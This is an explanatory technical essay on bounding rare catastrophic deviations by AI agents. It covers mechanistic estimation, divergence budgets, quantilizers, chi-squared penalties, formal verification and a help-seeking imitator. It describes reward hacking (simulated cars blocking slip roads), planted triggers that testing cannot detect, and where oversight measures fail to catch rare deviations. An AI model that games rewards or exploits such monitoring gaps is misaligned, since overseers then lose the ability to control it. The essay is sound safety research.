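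ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any level of precision, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, suggests that the principle could be used to formally define what it means to understand a network's mechanism.

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP is a simple network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the results. The experiments use untrained networks with random weights, and inputs that follow a bell curve.

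Their algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. The first two orders of these are the means and the covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate and more expensive. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a demanding enough target, a network n neurons wide takes about 1/n of the computation that sampling would need. (The proof covers polynomial functions, while most of the experiments used a standard non-polynomial one.)

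For networks with a width of 256 and two hidden layers, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling. With four hidden layers, they had 10 to 100 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers set the network's last step to output whether a value exceeded a high threshold, then gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695. At that probability, plain sampling is less accurate than always estimating zero.

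If the company could estimate the crash rate directly from the weights, it could also train the model to lower that estimate, even without sampling the odd signs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues tried a small version of this by training one random network to imitate another. It worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because their method has good guarantees only for random weights and training makes weights less random.

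They also make a bolder conjecture, that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure if it has the record of how the network was trained. If that is true, they point out, someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about their strategies, without having them play. The training record may be essential because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code teaches you nothing you couldn't learn from its outputs. If a network's weights could be scrambled like that, examining the finished network wouldn't help, so ARC plans to identify structure as training creates it.

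For now this is a research programme. According to the overview, ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in weights and using it to improve an estimate. ARC also has no worked-out way to handle real data, such as the queries people send to a chatbot, and no mathematical definition of the behaviour to prevent.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to improve the first part, the estimates for random networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledges that ARC's methods break down as networks get deeper and that even tiny trained networks are difficult. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, and the lowest error within a fixed amount of computation wins. The warm-up used networks 256 neurons wide with eight layers. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 layers and the total prize pool to more than $150,000,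 according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) describes networks 1,024 neurons wide with 16 layers and gives a submission deadline of 17 October. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method depends on depth divided by width, which would make the second phase considerably easier for it than the first.

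Wu and Hilton propose a way to try to catch triggers that nobody has thought of. Someone would write down a distribution of inputs so broad that it gives at least a tiny probability to everything the system could encounter in deployment, then estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour under that distribution. Catastrophic behaviour would have to be defined strictly enough that the system couldn't meet the definition by accident, since random inputs can cause random mistakes.

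This removes the need to name the trigger, but makes the probabilities far smaller. A distribution broad enough to cover every possible road scene might give the odd signs a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which an estimation method would have to distinguish from zero. The experiments on trained language models stop at about 10⁻⁹ because the researchers check their estimates by plain counting. Below that level, they can check an estimate only if they already know the true rate, as with the hash function.

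## Can worst-case predictability be measured, trained for or proved?

An overseer who wants a guarantee instead of an estimate can replace the average with a worst-case measure, which depends on the largest surprisal or probability ratio. If the delivery company could prove that training had made no behaviour more than 100 times as likely as it was under a trusted driver, it wouldn't need to know about the odd signs in advance. Several measures give more weight to the largest values than the average does, but they differ greatly in how much a one-in-a-million deviation changes the score.

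### Scores for the tail

Maximum surprisal is the largest surprisal of any trajectory the agent can produce. In the running example it is 19.9 bits, about a million times the average.

Harmless randomness also raises the maximum. A van that picks at random between two equally good lanes at each of 1,200 steps has a surprisal of 1,200 bits on every trip, so a crash that adds 20 bits doesn't stand out. For a language model, the string with the maximum surprisal is gibberish that no deployment will ever produce. If the predictor expects the crash once the signs are visible, the crash has low surprisal and the maximum won't reveal it.

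Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the mean of the worst fraction f of outcomes. Out of a million trips, the worst 0.1% are 1,000 trips, and only one of those is a crash. Their mean surprisal is therefore

$$\frac{0.000001\times 19.9}{0.001}=0.02\ \text{bits}$$

This is 1,000 times the overall average but still tiny. With f at one in 100,000 the mean is 2 bits, and it reaches 19.9 bits only when f is as small as one in a million. So the overseer would have to know roughly how rare the deviation is before choosing f. Ordinary variation makes the crashes even harder to detect. If the surprisal of ordinary trips follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 bit, the worst 0.1% of trips average 3.4 bits above the ordinary mean, and the crashes add less than 0.02 bits to that.

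The measure works better on losses. If a crash loses 1,000,000 and an ordinary trip earns 1, the worst 0.1% of trips lose about 1,000 each on average, which is easy to notice. But in a test of 10,000 trips the worst 0.1% is only ten trips, and in 99 out of 100 such tests none of them is a crash. Training on this measure has the same problem, because the agent can learn only from the worst trajectories sampled in its batches.

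Rényi divergences compare an agent with a reference policy, so they ignore any randomness that the two share. Write p(x) for the probability that the agent produces trajectory x, and p₀(x) for the probability under the reference policy. The divergence of order a is

$$D_a=\frac{1}{a-1}\,\log_2\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{p(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{a-1}$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio p/p₀. A Rényi divergence of order a, with a above 1, averages a power of the ratio and then takes the logarithm, which gives large ratios much more weight. It approaches KL divergence as a approaches 1, and the maximum divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest ratio, as a goes to infinity.

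An agent might produce a deviation once in a million trips that the reference policy produces once in a trillion, with all other behaviour in the same proportions.

| Order | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 (KL) | 0.00002 |
| 1.5 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 17.7 |
| Infinity (maximum) | 19.9 |

At order 2, the deviation contributes its probability of one in a million times a ratio of a million, which is 1. Ordinary trips contribute another 1, so the total is 2, and log₂ 2 is 1 bit.

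The order-2 divergence is still an average, though. If the agent deviated once in 100 million trips, 10,000 times as often as the reference policy, the order-2 divergence would be only 0.00014 bits, while the maximum divergence would be 13.3 bits.

### What each budget allows

A divergence budget must be large enough to allow useful learning. Suppose the reference policy takes a particularly good route on one trip in 100, and training should make that route standard. The probability of every such trip then rises 100-fold, a divergence of 6.64 bits at every order. With a smaller budget, the company couldn't make the better route standard.

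An agent could use the same budget on the barrier. Let ε₀ be the reference policy's probability of the deviation. A limit on the order-2 divergence is equivalent to a limit on the chi-squared divergence, χ² = 2^(D₂) − 1, and gives

$$\varepsilon\le\varepsilon_0+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\varepsilon_0(1-\varepsilon_0)},$$

while a limit on the maximum divergence gives simply

$$\varepsilon\le 2^{D_\infty}\,\varepsilon_0$$

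| Budget of 6.64 bits on | Highest probability for a one-in-a-trillion deviation | Expected in 100 million trips |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 18% | 18 million |
| Order-2 divergence | One in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum divergence | One in 10 billion | 0.01 |

Only the maximum divergence gives a limit that would satisfy the company. The order-2 budget is much better than the KL budget, but it still lets the deviation become ten million times more common.

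### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor designed the quantilizer, an agent that automatically stays within a maximum-divergence budget. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor was a researcher, motivates the design with the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's possible actions by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks from that fraction at random in the reference policy's proportions. With q at 1%, the van's planner could draw 1,000 trips from a model of trusted drivers, keep the ten with the best scores and drive one of them at random.

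The guarantee takes two lines to derive. A trajectory in the best fraction has probability p₀(x)/q, and any other trajectory has probability zero. For any event E, then,

$$P(E)=\frac{P_0(E\ \text{and in the best fraction})}{q}\;\le\;\frac{P_0(E)}{q}$$

The limit holds whatever E is, so it covers failures nobody has thought of. It also implies that, if harm is never negative, the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the reference policy's.

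No other agent does better under that condition. Suppose the company demands that average harm be at most 100 times the reference policy's, whatever the harm turns out to be. The harm might come from one trajectory alone, so the agent can't give any trajectory more than 100 times its reference probability. It gets the highest score within those caps by giving each trajectory its maximum allowed probability, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/100.

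*When to use quantilization* links the original theorems to a setting in which anything the designer left out of the score can only do harm. It also suggests that the reference policy will do little hidden harm, because people may forget to list some failures but should not forget the mistakes they often make themselves.

The strength of this limit depends on how rarely the reference drivers do the harmful thing. If trusted drivers go through a barrier once in a trillion trips, a quantilizer with q at 1% does so at most once in 10 billion. If they do it once in a million trips and it happens to score well, the quantilizer can do it as often as once in 10,000. Over the deployment's 100 million trips, that would be 10,000 crashes, compared with 100 for an agent that simply copied the drivers. Using a learned imitation of the drivers as the reference brings back the leftover probabilities that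 made KL budgets unreliable, although a quantilizer can multiply them by at most 1/q.

The agent must also select among whole trips rather than individual actions, because the allowed ratio compounds with each step. If a planner discards only the worst 1% of actions at each step, the ratio grows to 1/0.99^1,200, or about 173,000, over 1,200 steps. The ratio also compounds across trips, so if a disaster requires unusual behaviour on two separate trips, its probability can rise by a factor of 1/q².

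*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes an easy way to approximate a quantilizer with a language model, by sampling N responses and returning the best. This raises no event's probability by more than a factor of N, since at least one of the N samples has to contain the event. With N = 1, the model behaves like a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world but equally unlikely to solve a problem in quantum chemistry. The same limit applies to both outcomes, since both are rare under the reference policy. For a quantilizer to produce every time what the reference policy manages once in a million attempts, q, the top fraction of outputs it samples from, has to be one in a million, and a one-in-a-trillion disaster can then become a one-in-a-million one.

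*Explained simply quantilizers* rightly presents the choice of q as a matter of risk tolerance, because a smaller fraction makes the agent more effective and more dangerous. But the company can't work out the number of crashes from q until it knows ε₀, which is as hard to measure as ε was.

### Chi-squared penalties

Chi-squared divergence is easier to use in ordinary training than a cap on every ratio, because it is an average. It discourages rare deviations more than KL does because of how the charge changes as a response becomes more common. Under a KL penalty, using a response twice as often raises the charge per use by only 0.69 nats. Under a chi-squared penalty, the charge per use roughly doubles when the ratio is already large. With reward r and penalty strength β, the best policies satisfy

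$$\text{KL: }\frac{p}{p_0}=e^{(r-Z)/\beta}\qquad\qquad \chi^2\text{: }\frac{p}{p_0}=\frac{r-Z}{\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a negative value in the second formula means zero. (The second formula uses a penalty of β/2 times χ².)

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) combine the two penalties in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* and prove that this limits the largest ratio to about 1 + R/β, where R is the range of the reward. KL alone allows ratios up to about e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are 21 and 485 million. If a deviation starts at one trip in a trillion, the mixture would allow it in up to 21 trips per trillion, while KL alone would allow it in up to about one trip in 2,000.

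Their proof needs rewards with a limited range. For unlimited rewards, chi-squared divergence still gives a weaker guarantee, because

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[r]+\sqrt{\chi^2\,\mathrm{Var}_{p_0}(r)}$$

If the reward's variance under the reference policy is finite, a small chi-squared budget allows only a small gain in average reward. Heavy-tailed policies that achieve a large gain within a small KL budget therefore can't do so within a small chi-squared budget unless the variance is infinite. In the earlier example, where one response per million had a reward above a billion, the policy's KL divergence was only 0.000047 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about 10^15.

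Huang and colleagues also work through a small example about missing data. The reference policy gives a standard response, with a true reward of 0.5, half the time. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of one in 20,000. One has a true reward of 1, and the other, like all remaining responses, has a true reward of 0. About one in seven datasets of 10,000 comparisons contains neither rare response, and training can then mistake the bad one for the good one. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.01 gives the bad response essentially every time, while the policy with the mixed penalty gives it about 0.2% of the time, according to that penalty's formula.

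They tested the idea on summaries of forum posts with a small language model, Pythia-1b. They compared their chi-squared method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that learns from human comparisons without a separate reward model. Their version changes one line of DPO. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat a fixed set of baseline summaries. At β = 0.05, the two methods were level after one pass through the data, at 56.5% for the chi-squared version and 55.8% for DPO. After four passes, the rates were 48.0% and 38.0%. With β ten times smaller, the rates after four passes were 51.6% and 0.5%.

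Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared the penalties in five environments where training on a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for example, cars that earned reward for a high average speed blocked the slip roads so that the motorway could flow freely. The results for chi-squared are good but less one-sided than those of Huang and colleagues:

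- For a language model, true reward (as scored by a larger reward model) was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, where the reference policy scored 16.37 and training without a penalty 9.16. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the spread across KL's five runs.
- In a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, the best chi-squared version scored 9.17 and the best KL version 7.07.
- In a pandemic simulation, the best KL version did slightly better than the best chi-squared one.

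The quantity that the penalty compared mattered at least as much. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its choice of actions, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in the choice of actions achieved nothing in this simulation, while penalizing differences in how often each combination of state and action occurred cut the losses by about a third.

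All these experiments measured average quality, and none looked for deviations as rare as one in a million. They show that chi-squared penalties make training more stable when the reward is flawed, but the evidence linking this to rare events is mostly theoretical. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still used KL in 2026, and alternatives tended to last only one generation within a line of research.

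### Measuring ratios in states that hardly ever occur

A chi-squared penalty can act on a rare deviation only if the ratio there is known during training. In the example with a divergence of 1 bit, the true value of χ² is 1, but a batch of 10,000 trips usually contains no deviation and gives an estimate of about zero. One batch in 100 contains a deviation, and its estimate jumps to 100 or more.

For a language model, developers can at least calculate the exact ratio for any response they sample. For robots and simulators, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's, and convert its confidence into an estimate of the ratio. If neither policy's training data contains the odd signs, the discriminator has learned nothing about them.

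Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) encountered this problem while developing a stricter method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the agent against the worst possible true reward that has a given correlation with the flawed one in the states the reference policy visits. The correlation doesn't constrain the true reward in states that policy never visits, so the reward there could be arbitrarily low, and a perfectly trained agent would avoid those states.

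In practice, agents trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues went to some states that the reference policy rarely or never visited. Liu and colleagues traced this to undertrained discriminators, and training the discriminators more reduced the visits considerably. In two environments they detected no such visits by any agent, but they caution that the discriminator may have failed to recognise rare events. They leave how to handle such states as an open problem.

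Their worst-case scores need careful reading for the same reason. When an agent visited states missing from the reference data, they left those trajectories out of the score and reported separately how much time the agent spent there. The score therefore gives the worst reward only among the remaining trajectories. They also prove that the error in the estimated ratio shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the error may take 16 times as much data. That error is averaged over the reference policy's states, so a one-in-a-trillion event barely affects it.

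Trust region policy optimisation, which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, is an older method that also replaced a maximum with an average. It improves a policy in small steps, comparing the policy after each step with the one before. Its theory guarantees improvement if the predicted gain exceeds a penalty proportional to the largest KL divergence in any state. But a program can't check every state, and the theoretical penalty would have made the steps tiny. The practical algorithm instead limits the average divergence over a sample of states, typically to 0.01 nats. In a state that makes up one in a million of the sampled distribution, the policy could then diverge by 10,000 nats without exceeding the limit.

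Schulman and colleagues compared the two limits on a simple task, balancing a pole on a cart, and found that they worked about equally well. This is a sensible reason to use the average when teaching a robot to balance. The result doesn't carry over to a rare trigger, because balancing performance hardly depends on any single state.

### Searching and proving

Testing more samples can reveal a larger deviation than any seen so far, but it can't establish an upper limit. After any number of trips without incident, a self-driving van could still crash at a sign that none of those trips included. Searching specifically for failures is more efficient but has the same limitation. It can prove that a failure exists by finding one, but it can't rule out failures in places it didn't search. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient testing procedure can find certain kinds of planted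 deviation.

Ruling out a deviation requires reasoning about all the inputs at once. Formal verification of a neural network starts with a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, such as "for every sensor reading in this range, the steering angle stays below five degrees". The verifier either proves that the condition holds for the whole set or finds an input that breaks it.

The difficulty comes from the network's units, which in the most common design pass on a positive input and output zero otherwise. Once the on-or-off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but 300 units have 2^300 combinations of states, or about 10^90. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that exact verification of such networks is NP-complete, which means no method can be fast on every network unless many other famously hard problems also have fast solutions.

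Although verification is hard in the worst case, verifiers rarely need to go through all the combinations. They calculate a simple region that contains every possible output. If no point in the region breaks the condition, the condition is proved. If some point does, it may not be a possible output, so the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison of seven verifiers on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours for each set. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Often nobody knew the right answer in advance, so when two verifiers disagreed, the one that reported a violation had to supply an input that showed it.

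Some of the problems involve learned policies. The ACAS Xu benchmark consists of small networks, each with five inputs and 300 units, that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Several of the competing programs can also check a controller together with the system it controls. CORA, for example, can prove that a network will keep a car at a safe distance over a set period. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, gained a technique in 2025 that more than halved the time needed to check neural Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that must fall along every trajectory of a system, and it can prove that the system will settle down, with no limit on how long it runs.

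For controllers like these, a proof can rule out even a one-in-a-billion deviation. But someone has to specify the set of inputs it covers. A range for each of five sensor readings is easy to specify, but there is no known formula for "every camera image that shows a barrier" or "every prompt in which deleting the files would be harmful". A proof that covers small changes to 100 photographs of barriers doesn't cover a 101st photograph. Proofs about a whole trip also need a mathematical model of the van and the road, and the guarantee holds only as far as that model is accurate.

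Larger networks often mean settling for a weaker guarantee. NNV, another of the competing programs, has a mode that works better with large networks and many inputs, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. An overseer relying on that guarantee has to compare its failure probability with one in 100 million.

### An imitator that asks for help

A different approach is to build an agent that never does anything its demonstrator wouldn't do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed one for settings where the agent can't start over after a mistake, such as crashing a car.

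Their imitator, like the Bayesian one in the earlier discussion of KL budgets, weights candidate models of the demonstrator by how well they predict. It then ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. For each action, the imitator takes the lowest probability that any plausible model gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

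| | Ring road | Back streets | Through the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible model A | 98% | 2% | 0 |
| Plausible model B | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| Imitator acts | 95% | 2% | 0 |

Here the van asks for help on the remaining 3% of mornings. An ordinary Bayesian imitator would average the two models and sometimes drive through the barrier, but this imitator won't as long as at least one plausible model rules that out.

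If the true model of the demonstrator is on the plausible list, the imitator never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When it asks for help, the demonstrator acts instead. If it asks with probability θ, then at each step no action is more than 1 + θ times as likely overall as it would be under the demonstrator alone. But these limits multiply over time. If θ is 1% at each of 1,200 steps, the combined limit allows a particular sequence of actions over the whole trip to be about 153,000 times as likely as under the demonstrator.

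Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove several things about this agent. Let w be the true model's starting weight. The true model stays on the plausible list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so α should be a few orders of magnitude smaller than w. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is finite, so requests for help become rarer, although they may never stop completely. And if an event B has probability P_d(B) when the demonstrator acts throughout, then over t steps the probability that B happens under the imitator while the true model stays on the list is at most

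$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln\dfrac{t^2 s}{27\,P_d(B)}-3\ln\ln\!\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3\,P_d(B)^{1/3}}\Big)\right)^{3}},\qquad s=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big),$$

where |A| is the number of available actions. As P_d(B) goes to zero, so does the bound. An event that is impossible under the demonstrator stays impossible.

They tested the imitator on a toy problem. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by answering four yes-or-no questions about each meal, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants the answers in particular proportions and leaves once it is clear from the record that the proportions are wrong. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models and α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. Most steps involved no client,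 so the requests amount to about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations.

This saves the travel agent an impressive amount of time, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, 20 clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 15%. The theorem adds little. With equal starting weights, s in this example is about 2 × 10^50, and the bound falls below 1 only for events with a probability under the demonstrator of less than about e^(−6×10^19), so it gives no information about a one-in-a-trillion event. In practice, the theorem is useful only for events with zero probability under the demonstrator and as assurance that the imitator gets closer to the demonstrator as it learns.

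Even that depends on the true model being among the candidates from the start. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this assumption infeasible in many real settings, since any computer model of a person will be somewhat wrong. They hope that a good approximation would give a similar result, but don't prove it. The environment must also respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it.

In their later work on KL penalties, Cohen and colleagues propose this imitator as a reference policy. Because its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. This fixes the reference policy, but a KL budget limits only an average, so it still allows rare deviations. A quantilizer would combine better with the imitator, because the quantilizer's probability for any action would then be at most 1/q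 times the demonstrator's.

In some situations, the imitator may assign a low probability to every action, and then no agent can stay within its budget. The agent therefore has to be free to stop and ask a person, who has to remain available.

The imitator is as intractable as the ordinary Bayesian one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the plausible list, but they are reluctant to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic. In the running example, for instance, ten networks trained on the same 10,000 trips have probably never encountered the odd signs, so they may all make the same mistake about them.

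### Guarantees, assumptions and costs

| Approach | Guarantee | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum surprisal | No trajectory surprises the predictor by more than a set amount | Full knowledge of the policy; a predictor that doesn't expect the crash | Harmless randomness can dominate the figure |
| Mean of the worst fraction f | A limit on average surprisal or loss within that fraction | f close to the deviation's frequency; enough trajectories from the tail | Millions of trajectories for a one-in-a-million deviation |
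| Chi-squared budget | Probability of any event at most about ε₀ + √(χ²ε₀) | Accurate ratios in rare states; a trustworthy reference policy | Some lost reward; often a second network to estimate ratios |
| Quantilizer | Probability of any event at most ε₀/q | A trustworthy reference policy; selection among whole trajectories | About 1/q samples per choice; little ability beyond the reference policy's |
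| Exact verification | No violation for any input in a stated set | A formula for the inputs and the condition; a correct model of the surroundings | Running time that can grow exponentially with the network |
| Imitator that asks for help | Nothing the demonstrator would never do | The true model among the candidates; a small enough α | Continuing requests for help; no practical version |
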